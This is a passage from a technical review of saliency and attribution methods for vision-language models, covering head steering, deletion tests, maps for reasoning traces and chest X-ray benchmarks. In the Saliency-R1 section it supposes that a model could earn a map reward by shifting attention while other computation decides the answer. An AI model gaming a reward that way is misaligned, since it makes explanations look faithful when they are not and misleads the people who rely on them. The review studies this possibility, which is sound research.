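This is stronger evidence about the mechanism than a deletion curve gives, because it identifies components the model depends on. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their ranking shows where visual evidence comes from, but not what information the model extracts there or how it transforms that information. For the taxi histogram, such heads might explain how the model finds the bars but not how it compares them.

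### Necessary heads and heads that can steer

Redirecting heads and disabling them test different things. In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, Kadir and Sonntag (2026) ran both tests on the same heads of Qwen3-VL-8B. They varied the type of question, the pictures, and the words whose attention they measured, which gave 12 sets of 100 heads.

The researchers tested whether the model needed a set of heads by stopping those heads from attending to the picture. They then measured how much the probability of the correct answer fell, corrected for the change on unrelated pictures. Blocking the two most important sets, which came from the words of requests such as "Find the truck", lowered the probability by 0.116 and 0.126. Blocking 250 random sets from the same layers had an average effect of about zero. Blocking heads chosen by Gandikota and Bau's method also had no measurable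 effect.

To test steering, Kadir and Sonntag used grids of four photographs. They forced the heads to attend either to the photograph that showed the correct answer or to one that did not, and compared the probability of the correct answer in the two cases. None of the 12 sets of heads steered the model significantly better than random sets. Results for individual random sets ranged from −0.34 to 0.84, so comparing a discovered set with a single random set can be misleading. Both earlier head studies had used only one random set for their main comparison.

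This doesn't overturn the 83.1% in *Gaze Heads*, because the tasks were different and redirecting random heads also failed when Gandikota and Bau tried smaller or larger numbers of them. A more important qualification is that both teams steered so strongly that a head could attend only to the chosen region. Kadir and Sonntag did this by adding 10,000 to the region's attention scores before the model turned them into weights, which leaves no weight even for the words of the question.

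In a small pilot, they added 3 instead, which multiplies the region's weight relative to the text by about 20. The two sets of heads that the model needed most scored 0.87 and 0.79, while their random sets averaged −0.10 and 0.20. Each had only five random sets, but the result suggests that random heads steer as well as discovered ones only when the intervention is extreme. Blacking out patches of a picture causes a similar problem.

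Redundancy can also make an important head look unnecessary. Gandikota and colleagues used patching to find 32 heads that read the letter from the correct panel just before the model answers. They then blocked attention to the picture along different routes:

| What can still read the picture | Answers that stay the same |
|---|---|
| Everything except the 32 heads | 88.2% |
| Only the 32 heads and the word for the shape | 95.1% |
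| Everything except the 32 heads and a second route through the text | 2.6% |

In the second row, the 32 heads and the word for the shape are enough for nearly every answer. The heads look almost useless in the first row because information about the letter had also reached the words between the shape's name and the answer. Either route was enough, just as either dog was enough in the photograph of two dogs.

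The effect of redirecting heads also depends on how researchers choose them. Redirecting the 32 heads, chosen by their measured effect on the answer, moved the answer to the intended panel in 74.0% of cases, compared with 64.2% for the 100 heads from *Gaze Heads*, which were chosen by measuring attention. The 32 heads had an advantage because the test was close to the task on which researchers had found them. Still, strong attention to the right place was an imperfect guide to which heads controlled the answer.

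### Finding objects and judging where they are

A map that marks two objects might suggest that a model located them both and then compared their positions. In *Grounding Isn't Knowing*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether VLMs need to locate the objects first. They used 614 photographs in which one object was to the left of, to the right of, in front of or behind another. The models had to draw boxes around the objects and choose the relation from four options. The researchers then replaced the visual tokens of one object with an average token computed from many other pictures.

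| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion parameters | Box around the target | Spatial relation |
|---|---|---|
| Original tokens | 84.5% | 96.1% |
| Target's tokens replaced | 19.6% | 94.8% |
| Target's tokens and a one-token border replaced | 2.6% | 89.7% |

Two LLaVA models showed even smaller losses on relations, but these results are much weaker evidence because the models chose the correct relation only 25% and 40% of the time to begin with. Guessing would give about 25%.

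Liu and colleagues conclude that the model needs the rough layout but not precise locations. This seems reasonable, though the high score on relations doesn't mean the model can do without the object. They replaced the object's tokens after the vision encoder, when neighbouring tokens could already hold information about the object. A group of identical average tokens might also reveal where something is missing. When the researchers blocked all later tokens from attending to the object's tokens in every layer, both abilities got much worse.

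They also looked for the heads responsible for each ability. They took the state of one head at a time from a run on a photograph with the target object and copied it into a run on the same photograph without the object. The two tasks shared only two or three of the ten heads that most improved each one, depending on the model. This suggests that largely different heads support the two abilities, but not that the abilities are independent, since disabling the heads that mattered for drawing boxes also greatly reduced accuracy on relations.

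The lower parts of these rankings may not mean much. In Qwen2.5-VL, the two lists of 50 heads had three in common, about as many as two random lists of 50 from its 784 heads would share. Liu and colleagues had at most 50 pairs of photographs per model, so many of the smaller effects could be noise.

Copying the states of some heads from one run into another made the answers worse. If those heads normally lowered accuracy, disabling them should have raised it, but accuracy gradually fell. Liu and colleagues attribute the negative effects to a mismatch between the copied state and the rest of the run. A state copied from another picture's run, like a black square in a photograph, can be unlike what the model normally processes.

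### When deletion and internal evidence agree

Kadir and Sonntag compare the two kinds of evidence on 120 grids of four photographs. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 98% of the questions correctly. When they greyed out the photograph that contained the answer, accuracy fell to 25%, which is chance. They then left the pixels unchanged and hid that photograph only from selected sets of 100 attention heads. Hiding it from the eight sets they had found using the words of the question or the answer produced 25 to 53% of the largest effect that greying out could have. Hiding it from the other four sets, which they had found using the last word of the prompt, produced at most 1%.

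Greying out shows that the answer depends on the right photograph, and hiding the photograph from selected heads shows that a substantial part of this dependence passes through fewer than a tenth of the heads. The remaining 47 to 75% can't be assigned to the other heads, because some of them may compensate when the photograph is hidden from the selected ones.

Researchers could use the same approach to study the taxi histogram. Suppose deleting the tallest bar and its label sharply lowers the score for "40 km", and deleting regions of the same shape elsewhere does not. The researchers could then copy internal states from this chart into a run on another chart, with different labels and its tallest bar in a different place. If the first chart's tallest bar is the third from the left, and the second chart's is the fifth, the new answer would indicate what the copied state contained:

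| Answer after copying | What the copied state probably contained |
|---|---|
| The second chart's label under its fifth bar | Nothing that affected the answer |
| The second chart's label under its third bar | The position of the chosen bar |
| "40 km" | The finished answer |

If states from middle layers gave the label under the third bar and states from later layers gave "40 km", this would be good evidence that the model chooses a bar first and then reads its label. A deletion test couldn't establish that order, but it would still be useful for checking whether the bar and the label matter in the original chart, including through routes that the researchers had not thought to patch.

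Together, the two results would support the claim that the answer depends on that bar and its label, and that at least part of this dependence passes through a state that represents the bar's position. They would not show whether the model compared heights or picked out the largest block of colour. To test this, the researchers could add a bar to the picture that is shorter than the tallest one but much wider.

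## Maps for models that write out their reasoning

Many VLMs now write a reasoning trace, sometimes thousands of words long, before they answer. In the trace, a model can count bars or read labels. It can take information from the picture at an early step and then use what it wrote to answer, so a deletion test on the answer alone may miss the region the information came from.

### Keeping the written steps or starting again

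Suppose someone shows a VLM a photograph of a road and asks for the speed limit. The model writes "The sign says 40", then "so the limit is 40". A researcher paints over the sign, which changes the probability of "40" at each step:

| | With the sign | Without the sign |
|---|---|---|
| "40" in the first step | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| "40" in the answer, after a first step of "40" | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| "40" in the answer, after any other first step | 0.01 | 0.01 |

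Fixed-answer scoring leaves "The sign says 40" in place, so the answer's probability falls only from 0.98 to 0.97. If the model writes the whole response afresh, the probability of the answer "40" falls from 0.93 to 0.11. For a picture $I$, a written trace $r$ and an answer $a$, the calculation is

$$P(a \mid I) = \sum_r P(r \mid I)\,P(a \mid r, I)$$

Keeping the text changes the picture only in the last factor, for a single trace. Writing afresh changes it in both.

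Keeping the text tests whether the model still needs the sign after writing down what it says, while having the model write afresh tests whether it would have reached the same answer without the sign. A nearly flat curve is the correct result when the text is kept, but it doesn't show that the sign didn't matter.

A researcher can also keep the text unchanged and score every step, not just the last. The log-probability of the first "40" falls by 2.25 and that of the second by 0.01, which shows that the sign mainly affected the first. The average fall over a 200-token trace would be only about 0.011.

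Scoring the steps doesn't show that the answer used them. To test that, the researcher could leave the sign unchanged and edit the written step to "The sign says 30". If the answer becomes 30, it depends on the written step.

Having the model write its reasoning afresh also has drawbacks. The traces vary from run to run, so 20 runs would estimate the probability of 0.11 with a standard error of about 0.07. At 20 runs per step, a deletion curve with 20 steps would need 400 complete traces. The model may also start reasoning about the damage, for example by writing that someone has covered the sign, so the choice of replacement can affect the result in more ways.

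### Separating the image from the earlier text

In *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) keep the earlier text and explain whichever words the user selects. Their method, Eagle, divides the picture into about 64 regions and ranks them with a greedy search. At each step it adds the region that most increases the sum of two scores. One is the probability of the selected words when the model sees only the chosen regions, and the other is how improbable the words become when those regions are missing. Ranking all 64 regions requires trying 2,080 combinations.

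Eagle then restores the regions in ranked order and tracks the probability $p_r$ of each word after $r$ regions. The influence of the image on that word is

$$I = \sum_{r=1}^{n}\left(p_r - \min_{1 \le j \le n} p_j\right)$$

A high value means that the word depends on the image, and a low value means that it depends on "language priors". The second "40" in the speed-limit example would score close to zero. That score is correct given the text already written, but the label "language priors" is misleading because the text this word depends on came from the sign. A user would have to select the first "40" to find that out.

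The formula can also miss the image's influence, because its minimum leaves out the probability for the empty picture. If adding the first region raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.95 and it stays there, the influence is zero, even though the word depended on the image. This may be rare with 64 small regions, but a number on a sign could easily fit into one of them. The algorithm in the paper's appendix uses a different formula, which adds up how far each probability is below the highest one. For probabilities of 0.2, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9, the main formula gives 2.1 and the appendix formula gives 0.7. For 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.9, the two results are swapped.

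Eagle beat the best rival method on captions from a VLM with 7 billion parameters. Its deletion area was 0.460 against 0.507 (lower is better), and its insertion area was 0.701 against 0.561 (higher is better). Eagle was bound to do well, because its search directly optimises what the two tests measure. When Chen and colleagues searched with the deletion-like score alone, the deletion area was almost as good (0.461), but the insertion area dropped to 0.618.

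Eagle's lead was smaller on questions about pictures, with deletion scores of 0.700 against 0.721. Chen and colleagues attribute this to answers that rely more on reasoning and language priors. Their experiments used short outputs, so the problem could be much larger with long reasoning traces.

In one experiment, the models did answer afresh, on questions they had got wrong about whether an object was in a picture. Removing at most 10% of the regions corrected 74 to 80% of the errors with Eagle, compared with 35 to 42% with the best rival method for each model. In one case, removing the head of a fork let the model recognise the spoon partly hidden behind it. But Eagle used the correct answer to search for regions, and the comparison had no random control. Because the questions were yes-or-no, some corrections may have come from damage to the image that happened to flip the model's answer.

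### Discounting what earlier words explain

Another approach is to remove the influence of earlier words from the map itself. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs*, introduced TAM, the rival method in several of the comparisons above, because they found that earlier words could leave irrelevant highlights in the maps of later ones. Liang and colleagues developed the idea further. They make a map for a word by converting each visual token's internal state into a score for that word. They average three such maps, made with the image at different sizes, and then:

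1. They make a map for every earlier word.
2. They average these maps into a context map $C$, giving more weight to words whose 50 likeliest candidates differ most from those of the word they want to explain.
3. They find the multiple $\beta$ of $C$ that best fits the word's own map $A$, subtract it, and discard negative values.

$$R = A - \beta C, \qquad \beta = \frac{\langle A, C\rangle}{\langle C, C\rangle}$$

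Suppose the map for "40" gives the sign a score of 0.9 and the road and sky 0.3 each, while the context map gives the sign and road 0.6 each and the sky 0.3. Then $\beta = 1$, and the subtraction leaves 0.3 for the sign and nothing for the rest. But if the context map also gave the sign 0.9 and the others 0.3, because earlier words such as "sign" referred to the same place, nothing would remain. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that shared evidence biases the result. In their measurements on object words, the subtraction removed 83% of the score outside the object, but also 58% of the score inside it.

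These maps can't distinguish the two mentions of "40" the way a deletion test does. The visual tokens come before the written words, and tokens can't attend to later ones, so nothing the model writes can change the visual tokens. The two maps are therefore identical before the subtraction, although the first "40" depends on the sign and the second hardly does. The subtraction may make the maps differ, but it uses the similarity between maps and between word predictions, and doesn't measure what happens when the sign is removed.

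With the earlier text kept, the full method beat TAM on deletion in all four models tested. In one model, deleting 30% of the picture lowered a word's log-probability by 2.94, compared with 2.57 for TAM. It is hard to say how much of this improvement came from discounting context, because the researchers compared the method's components only by how well the maps matched human outlines. On that measure, discounting helped more than combining image sizes. The texts were one-sentence captions, which have far fewer earlier words to discount than a reasoning trace.

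### Estimating effects while the model writes

Kang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model*, score each step of the reasoning as the model writes it. For a region $R_k$ and a step $S$, they define the effect as

$$\Delta_k(S) = \sum_{t \in S}\left[\log P(y_t \mid I, q, y_{<t}) - \log P(y_t \mid I \setminus R_k, q, y_{<t})\right]$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the text already written. This is the step-by-step measure that gave 2.25 and 0.01 for the speed limit. They remove a region by preventing any later token from attending to its visual tokens, which avoids painting over pixels but leaves whatever the encoder has already copied to neighbouring tokens.

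Measuring these effects exactly takes an extra run for every region, so Kang and colleagues' system, vStream, learns to predict them. It groups the visual tokens into 16 to 128 regions that roughly follow objects and blocks of text. For each region and step, it averages each head's attention, then combines the averages using one learned weight per head. They trained the weights on 2,000 examples, each with 32 random combinations of hidden regions, in about four and a half hours on one GPU.

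These are the results for an 8-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning:

| Method | Correlation with measured effects | Fall in log-probability without the top five regions | Seconds per ten tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| vStream | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.024 |
| AttnLRP | 0.71 | 0.89 | 2.60 |
| TAM | 0.69 | 0.99 | 1.90 |
| Average attention | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.020 |
| Random | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.010 |

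So vStream roughly matches the best slow methods in about a hundredth of the time. It also does much better than plain attention while using the same weights as input, which suggests that some heads are far more informative than others. The 0.31 for random scores is strange, because random rankings of regions should have an average correlation of zero. Perhaps methods score higher for predicting that hiding more regions does more damage. In that case, the correlations of around 0.7 are less impressive than they look, though the second column still separates the methods clearly.

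An estimator trained on one kind of task also did worse on the others. The correlation was 0.70 to 0.74 on the kind of task it was trained on, such as mathematics or documents, and 0.53 to 0.65 on the others. Training on a mixture of tasks removed most of this problem.

Kang and colleagues used vStream to compare successful and unsuccessful reasoning traces by tracking how the estimated effects moved between regions from step to step. The paths of unsuccessful traces were twice as long and nearly twice as winding as those of successful ones. After 30% of the trace, a measure of this winding could distinguish a failure from a success 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

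Unstable use of the image is one possible explanation. But the researchers trained the estimator only on traces that ended in correct answers, and its predictions became less accurate about 20% of the way through incorrect ones. Some of the apparent wandering could therefore be error in the estimates. Measuring the effects exactly on a sample of both kinds of trace would show whether it is.

### Rewarding a model for the right map

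Gong and colleagues want to map the whole route from the image through the reasoning to the answer. They multiply the attention from the answer to the reasoning words by the attention from the reasoning words to the image. For example, if the attention weight from the final "40" to the earlier "40" is 0.5, and the weight from the earlier "40" to the sign is 0.3, the product is 0.15. They use these products in place of the direct attention weights in the saliency method described at the start.

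They call this a heuristic, and it doesn't follow a real path through the model because it multiplies attention weights from the same layer. What a reasoning word picks up from the image in one layer can reach the answer only in a higher layer. The model also passes the number on by writing it down, which the attention weights don't capture.

The Saliency-R1 training method uses these maps as part of a reward. After preliminary training on about 273,000 written examples, the model answers each of 8,080 questions eight times. Each response earns up to one point for a correct answer, one for the right format, and one for the share of its map that falls inside a box people drew around the relevant region. Training then makes responses with above-average rewards more likely. When two responses are both correct, training therefore favors the one with a larger share of its map inside the box.

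For a model with 7 billion parameters, the results were:

| | Share of the map inside the box | Highest point inside the box |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 19.3% | 24.5% |
| Trained without the map reward | 25.3% | 32.6% |
| Trained with the map reward | 30.1% | 38.6% |

More than half of the improvement came without any reward for the map. Adding that reward also raised average accuracy on nine benchmarks by 1.5 points, though about half of that gain came from a single test of spotting the odd one out. A model rewarded only for its maps was slightly more accurate on average than one rewarded for format and correct answers but not for maps. This would be hard to explain if the training had changed only how the maps look.

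The deletion results don't help with this question. Gong and colleagues ran those tests on the original 3-billion-parameter model as it described pictures, before any of the training. With 15% of the pixels deleted on one collection, their maps scored 59.3, against 71.5 for the best rival (lower is better). On another collection, with 30% deleted, AttnLRP scored 44.6 and their maps scored 49.2. These results are evidence for the basic maps on captions, but Gong and colleagues didn't test the maps traced through reasoning words this way, or use deletion to test whether training made the reasoning more faithful.

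A model can earn the map reward either by relying more on the region inside the box or by moving attention there while other parts of the computation determine the answer. The second is possible because the maps leave out indirect effects. Twelve volunteers rated the trained model's maps 4.5 out of 5 on average, against 3.6 for the original model's, but they were judging how sensible the maps looked, so their ratings don't rule out the second possibility.

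The most relevant evidence comes from a test in which Gong and colleagues added noise to the pictures. The trained model lost more accuracy than the original when the noise was inside the boxes. They also say it lost less than the original when the noise was in the background, but in their figures its loss is equal or slightly larger. This suggests that training made the model depend more on the regions inside the boxes, but not less on the background. It doesn't show that the information passes through the written reasoning.

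To find out, researchers could change the sign to 30 and see whether both the written step and the answer change. They could then restore the sign and change only the written step. If the answer follows the text more often after training, it has come to depend more on the written reasoning. They should also compare the maps with measured deletion effects before and after training. If more of the highlighting falls inside the boxes but the maps predict those effects less well, training has made the maps more plausible and less faithful.

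### Changing the picture after the reasoning

Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, tested what happens when a model's written reasoning conflicts with the picture. They made 800 pairs of similar pictures in which the same question, usually a mathematical one, has a different answer for each picture. After a model had reasoned about the first picture and reached an answer, they added a sentence such as "Wait, let me check the image again" in the model's own voice, swapped in the second picture, and let the model continue.

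This compares keeping the text with writing afresh, using a contradictory picture instead of a deletion. In a separate condition, a user asked the model to check the image again. The percentages of correct answers for the second picture were:

| Qwen3-VL model | No earlier reasoning | Model says it will check | User asks it to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, ordinary | 69.1 | 46.6 | 58.2 |
| 8B, reasoning | 76.0 | 36.6 | 67.5 |
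| 235B, ordinary | 81.1 | 61.3 | 77.9 |
| 235B, reasoning | 88.8 | 34.1 | 85.4 |

The paper labels the first column inconsistently, so its figures may come from the other picture in each pair, but accuracy on the two pictures never differed by more than 6.3 points. Accuracy fell by 18 to 60 points across all 15 models when the model itself announced the check. Models trained to reason at length usually did worse than their ordinary versions, and larger models were not reliably better. Accuracy was lower when Shi and colleagues kept more of the earlier reasoning.

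When a model misreads a sign, its text contradicts the picture, much as it does after the picture is swapped, and checking is meant to catch such mistakes. This is a reply to the objection that nobody changes the picture during normal use, so a model has good reason to rely on what it has already written. The models also often wrote sentences similar to the added one themselves, and swapping the picture at those points gave about the same accuracy or lower, so the results probably aren't due to the added sentence being unnatural. All 15 models were open, because the test requires inserting text into a model's response, so the results may not carry over to the leading closed models.

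The large recovery when a user asks shows that the models could still read the second picture. Shi and colleagues attribute the difference to attention. In one layer of the smaller reasoning model, attention to the image rose from 2.5 to 5.0 after the model's own sentence, and from 1.8 to 6.5 after the user's request. They call the first increase marginal, although attention roughly doubled. When they doubled the attention weights on the image as the model continued, accuracy rose from 36.6% to 54.8%. Attention therefore seems to be part of the cause, though accuracy was still well below 76.0%.

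A model's statement that it is looking at the image again is therefore weak evidence that the image has any new influence on its answer. An attention map made at that moment is not much stronger evidence, because it could show attention to the image doubling just before the model repeats an answer that the image contradicts.

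## Whether any test can serve as ground truth

Researchers can't tell whether a deletion test picks the right saliency maps unless they have some other way of knowing which maps are right. This is clearest when they also use deletion to make the maps.

### Maps built to pass the test

To make an occlusion map, researchers black out one patch of an image at a time and record how far the answer's score falls. A deletion test on that map begins by blacking out the highest-scoring patch and recording the fall, which repeats a measurement already in the map. According to *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026), a method that zeroes one word at a time should therefore be the theoretical upper bound in deletion tests on text. That claim is slightly too strong, because deleting one thing at a time can miss evidence that appears twice.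 In a photograph of two dogs, deleting either one alone doesn't change the answer to "Is there a dog?", so an occlusion map would give the dogs the same score as the grass. Still, occlusion maps have a large advantage in deletion tests over maps made from attention.

In *Learn to Rank*, Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) trained a network to draw maps with the best possible deletion and insertion scores. On one image classifier, the maps' deletion area was 0.138, against 0.142 for the best earlier method. Training the network on the same two scores for three more steps on each test picture lowered the area to 0.122. The researchers acknowledge that the scores are only proxies for a good explanation. They trained on blocks of pixels because a network that adjusted single pixels could learn to exploit the classifier's weaknesses instead of finding its evidence. They also checked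 the maps with ROAD, which, like the deletion test, removes pixels in the map's order, and with human outlines of objects, which test plausibility.

If a saliency map is meant to show only the effects of deletion, it seems reasonable to judge it by a deletion test. The score then shows how well the method searched for those effects, but not whether they are what a reader of the map wants to know about. *Less is More* (2025) argues that explanations should be evaluated "not by humans but by objective faithfulness metrics", and uses deletion and insertion. Those scores are objective in that anyone who repeats the test gets the same number, but they aren't independent of a method that optimises them.

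Without an independent standard, it is also hard to prove a deletion test wrong. *Attribution Through the Decoder* (2026) compares maps for a model's final prediction with maps for the raw numbers used to calculate it. The maps for the raw numbers sometimes did better on the deletion test. The paper does not conclude that the test failed, because establishing this "would require independent ground truth".

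### Expert boxes checked by editing

Because a model may not use the evidence that people see, Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, start from boxes drawn by experts and keep only the ones that a model demonstrably depends on:

1. They ask a VLM whether there is evidence of a particular finding in an X-ray, and keep the question if the model answers correctly.
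2. An image editor called RadEdit redraws the inside of the box without the finding. The model's answer has to change.
3. RadEdit redraws everything outside the box, once with the instruction to show no such finding and once with the instruction to show no abnormality. The answer has to stay the same both times.

The resulting benchmark, MedGround-Bench, has 3,940 cases from six open VLMs with 3 to 12 billion parameters, which answered questions from three collections of X-rays. The model answered directly in 1,880 cases and wrote out its reasoning first in the other 2,060. Each case applies to only one model, because another model may have used different evidence for the same answer.

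Xiong and colleagues then tested 11 existing methods. They converted every map to boxes and computed the overlap with the reference boxes (shared area divided by combined area). These are some of the results for direct answers, in percent:

| Method | ImaGenome | VinDR-CXR | PadChest-GR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 2.7 | 0.7 | 2.8 |
| Single attention head | 15.9 | 6.9 | 14.3 |
| RISE | 19.2 | 10.1 | 16.8 |
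| Occlusion | 22.2 | 13.6 | 20.6 |
| Grad-CAM | 34.5 | 8.5 | 20.3 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 39.2 | 7.7 | 22.7 |
| MedFocus | 54.3 | 14.9 | 33.0 |

The paper concludes that none of the existing methods reliably identifies the evidence behind the models' answers. Its own method, MedFocus, locates 11 anatomical regions, such as each lung and the outline of the heart, and blacks out a box around each one. It also blacks out four pairs, such as both lungs together. It then uses fixed-answer scoring and marks the region or pair whose removal lowers the probability most. If no region's removal cuts the probability by more than a quarter, it marks the whole picture.

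MedFocus is thus also a deletion method, but the reference cases come from a different kind of intervention, so the comparison is less circular than a deletion test on an occlusion map.

### What the filter keeps

Very few questions pass all three steps. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 75.3% of the questions wrongly when it had to answer directly. It answered another 22.4% correctly, but these failed one of the editing checks, which left 2.3%. Across all six models and both ways of answering, about 5% of model-question pairs passed.

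Every question asks about a finding that is present in the X-ray, so the correct answer is always yes. A model that says yes to almost everything therefore passes the first step of the filter easily and then fails the second. Gemma3-4B, for example, was right on 84.7% of the ImaGenome questions, but only 3.0% passed the whole filter. Because a tendency to say yes can produce this gap, the gap doesn't establish that most of the correct answers were right for the wrong reasons.

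The filter also necessarily excludes cases with redundant evidence. If something outside the box is enough for a yes, redrawing the inside won't change the answer. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that this may exclude findings that doctors judge from the whole picture, such as an enlarged heart, which they recognise by comparing its width with the chest's. They point out that the filter keeps findings spread over several regions. On ImaGenome, findings in more than two regions made up 27.8% of the questions and 44.7% of the cases that passed the filter.

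RadEdit edits all of a finding's boxes together, so this answers the objection for duplicates inside the boxes but not outside them. The increase may also be due to box size. A larger box gives RadEdit more of the picture to change in the second step and less in the third, so it should pass both more easily. A box around the entire X-ray would pass the third step automatically.

A model can also change its answer in response to the editing itself. In *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026), researchers erased lesions from medical images. A version of Gemini 4 still reported the lesion in 32.8% of cases with one editing tool, but in only 8.8% with another, because it recognised the second tool's smooth fillings as edits. The third step in MedGround-Bench protects against a model that changes its answer whenever it notices an edit, but not against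 one that does so only when the edit is where the finding should be.

Finally, the benchmark contains only correct answers. Xiong and colleagues defend this by arguing that nobody knows what the right map for a wrong answer would be. But this means the benchmark doesn't test whether saliency maps can explain a model's mistakes, which is one of their main uses.

### Boxes larger than the evidence

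A box that passes the filter contains something that matters to the model. It needn't be evidence throughout. Suppose a box covers 40% of an X-ray and the model relies on a spot inside it that covers 4%:

| The map marks | Overlap with the box | Share of the marked area inside the box |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the spot | 10% | 100% |
| The whole picture | 40% | 40% |

The perfect map scores a quarter as much as a map that contains no information. These proportions are realistic. Gradient-weighted attention covered almost all of every reference box, apparently by marking nearly the whole picture, so its overlap is roughly the share of the picture that the boxes take up. That share is about 39% on ImaGenome, 8% on VinDR-CXR and 23% on PadChest-GR. The method was still the best of the existing ones on two of the three collections.

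Xiong and colleagues checked whether poorly chosen thresholds had lowered the other methods' scores. Choosing the best threshold for each model raised the average overlap from 14.0 to 25.3% for the attention head, from 13.2 to 26.4% for integrated gradients, and from 20.4 to 25.8% for occlusion. The tuned maps did about as well on this measure as marking everything, which would score about 26.3%.

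The share of the marked area that falls inside the box is a fairer measure than overlap, since it doesn't penalise a map for being more precise than the box. On ImaGenome, random marks would score about 39%. Occlusion scored 60%, the attention head 48%, Grad-CAM 45% and attention rollout 13%. These results support the negative verdict better than the overlap scores do, because most of the methods were close to chance or below it.

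The conclusion about RISE is less certain because Xiong and colleagues used 64 random masks to score 784 patches, whereas Petsiuk and colleagues used thousands of masks.

### Anatomy in the method and in the answer key

The comparison on ImaGenome has a more specific problem. Wu, Agu and colleagues (2021), in *Chest ImaGenome Dataset for Clinical Reasoning*, built this dataset by linking each finding in a radiologist's report to a part of the anatomy, and the boxes mark only the anatomy. If a report mentions a cloudy patch in the right lung, the reference box surrounds the whole right lung rather than the patch.

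MedFocus takes its 11 regions, and the normal X-rays it uses to locate them in a new picture, from the same collection. On ImaGenome it therefore chooses from nearly the same boxes as the reference boxes it is scored against, while every other method has to draw its own. Its lead is also largest there, at 54.3% against 39.2%. In VinDR-CXR the boxes surround findings rather than anatomical regions, and the lead over occlusion shrinks to 14.9% against 13.6%. A larger share of the area occlusion marked was inside those boxes (22% against 16%). But MedFocus kept a clear lead on PadChest-GR, which also has boxes for findings, so the shared regions can't explain all of its success.

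When the models wrote out their reasoning, MedFocus chose the pair of lungs in about three quarters or more of the ImaGenome cases. Blacking out both lungs will usually lower a score more than blacking out one, and MedFocus does not penalize larger regions. A useful control would be a rule that always marks both lungs without running the model. It would show how much of the overlap comes from where findings in chest X-rays usually are.

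### Black boxes against realistic edits

MedFocus did better when it blacked regions out than when RadEdit replaced them with healthy tissue, with an average overlap of 37.9% compared with 32.3%. This is surprising because RadEdit also made the edits used to select the cases. The result seems to weaken the worry that black patches mislead a model by making the image look strange.

But the overlap score depends only on which region comes first. If black boxes disturbed the model equally everywhere, all the falls would grow and the order would stay the same. And if larger black boxes disturbed it more, MedFocus would tend to choose larger regions, which would help it against large reference boxes. The details fit this second possibility:

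| What MedFocus removed | Method | Overlap | Share of reference box covered | Share of marked area inside the box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box around the region | Black | 37.9% | 77.7% | 45.4% |
| Box around the region | RadEdit | 32.3% | 64.8% | 44.5% |
| Exact outline of the region | Black | 33.8% | 69.7% | 43.6% |
| Exact outline of the region | RadEdit | 32.7% | 65.0% | 45.2% |

Nearly all of the gain from black boxes came from covering more of the reference box. With exact outlines, black fill was only about one point ahead. RadEdit may also have done worse for other reasons, such as leaving some of the finding in place.

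Xiong and colleagues used a control to test for damage from the black boxes. The original answer had an average probability of 0.22 after they blacked out the region MedFocus had chosen and 0.57 after they blacked out a box of the same size elsewhere in the picture, so the location mattered. The size of the gap is less informative, because MedFocus had chosen its region for the large fall in probability that a black box caused there. Choosing the region with RadEdit and then comparing black boxes there and elsewhere would avoid this problem.

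So covering regions with black boxes seems good enough to find roughly which part of a chest X-ray matters. A deletion curve needs more precise measurements, because the area under it depends on the size of every drop in the model's score as well as on which region causes the largest drop.

### A word planted in a grid

Researchers can avoid arguments about boxes by making the pictures themselves. In *Needle in a Patched Haystack*, Zimmermann and Boussard (2025) divide a picture into a grid that matches the model's patches and make one patch special. In the easiest version, the special patch is black on a white page. In the others, it contains a word, and the remaining patches are blank, repeat a different word, or contain filler text. A map succeeds if its highest score is on the special patch. The researchers move that patch through every position in the grid, which nobody can do with the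 evidence in a real photograph.

The tests covered maps from Gemma-3 and from ColPali and ColQwen, two models that search for document pages. These maps show how similar each patch's vector is to the vector of a word in the query. On the easiest version, ColPali's highest score never fell on the black patch, although that patch usually had one of the highest scores. The quality of ColQwen's maps depended on where the patch was, with a bias towards the bottom left. The maps generally improved as the pages looked more like real documents.

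It isn't clear that all of these failures belong to the maps. The search models give a page $d$ the following score for a query $q$:

$$\text{score}(q,d) = \sum_i \max_j\, \langle E_q(i), E_d(j)\rangle$$

Here $E_q(i)$ is the vector of the query's $i$-th word and $E_d(j)$ the vector of the page's $j$-th patch. Each word contributes its similarity to only one patch, the most similar one. A map that peaks at that patch correctly identifies what the model used, even if the model should have used a different patch. Zimmermann and Boussard specify where the evidence is, but don't check that the model's output depends on it. When a map misses the evidence, their test therefore can't show whether the map is wrong or the model used the wrong patch.

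### Models forced to use a known feature

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, found a way to guarantee that a model uses the planted feature. They took photographs of two similar bird species and relabelled each photograph by coin toss, so the bird no longer gave any clue to the label. Then they changed every photograph with the positive label, for example by adding a watermark or blurring part of it. A model that ignores the change can be right only half the time on average, so one that reaches 95% must be using it.

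The coin toss matters because planting a feature doesn't guarantee that the model will rely on it. Adebayo and colleagues had earlier trained a classifier on pictures of dogs and birds whose backgrounds matched the labels perfectly, and assumed that a correct map should mark only the background. Zhou, Booth and colleagues found that a model trained on those pictures could do well from the animal alone, the background alone, or both.

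Of the 100 models, 70 were more than 95% accurate. A correct map of one of these models should place nearly all of the importance in the altered area. SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, did best of the five methods, placing 69% of the importance there on average when the area took up 40% of the picture. No method did well on every kind of change. The maps often found a watermark that was present but missed the empty area from which the model could tell there was none, and a brain scan that shows no tumour poses the same difficulty.

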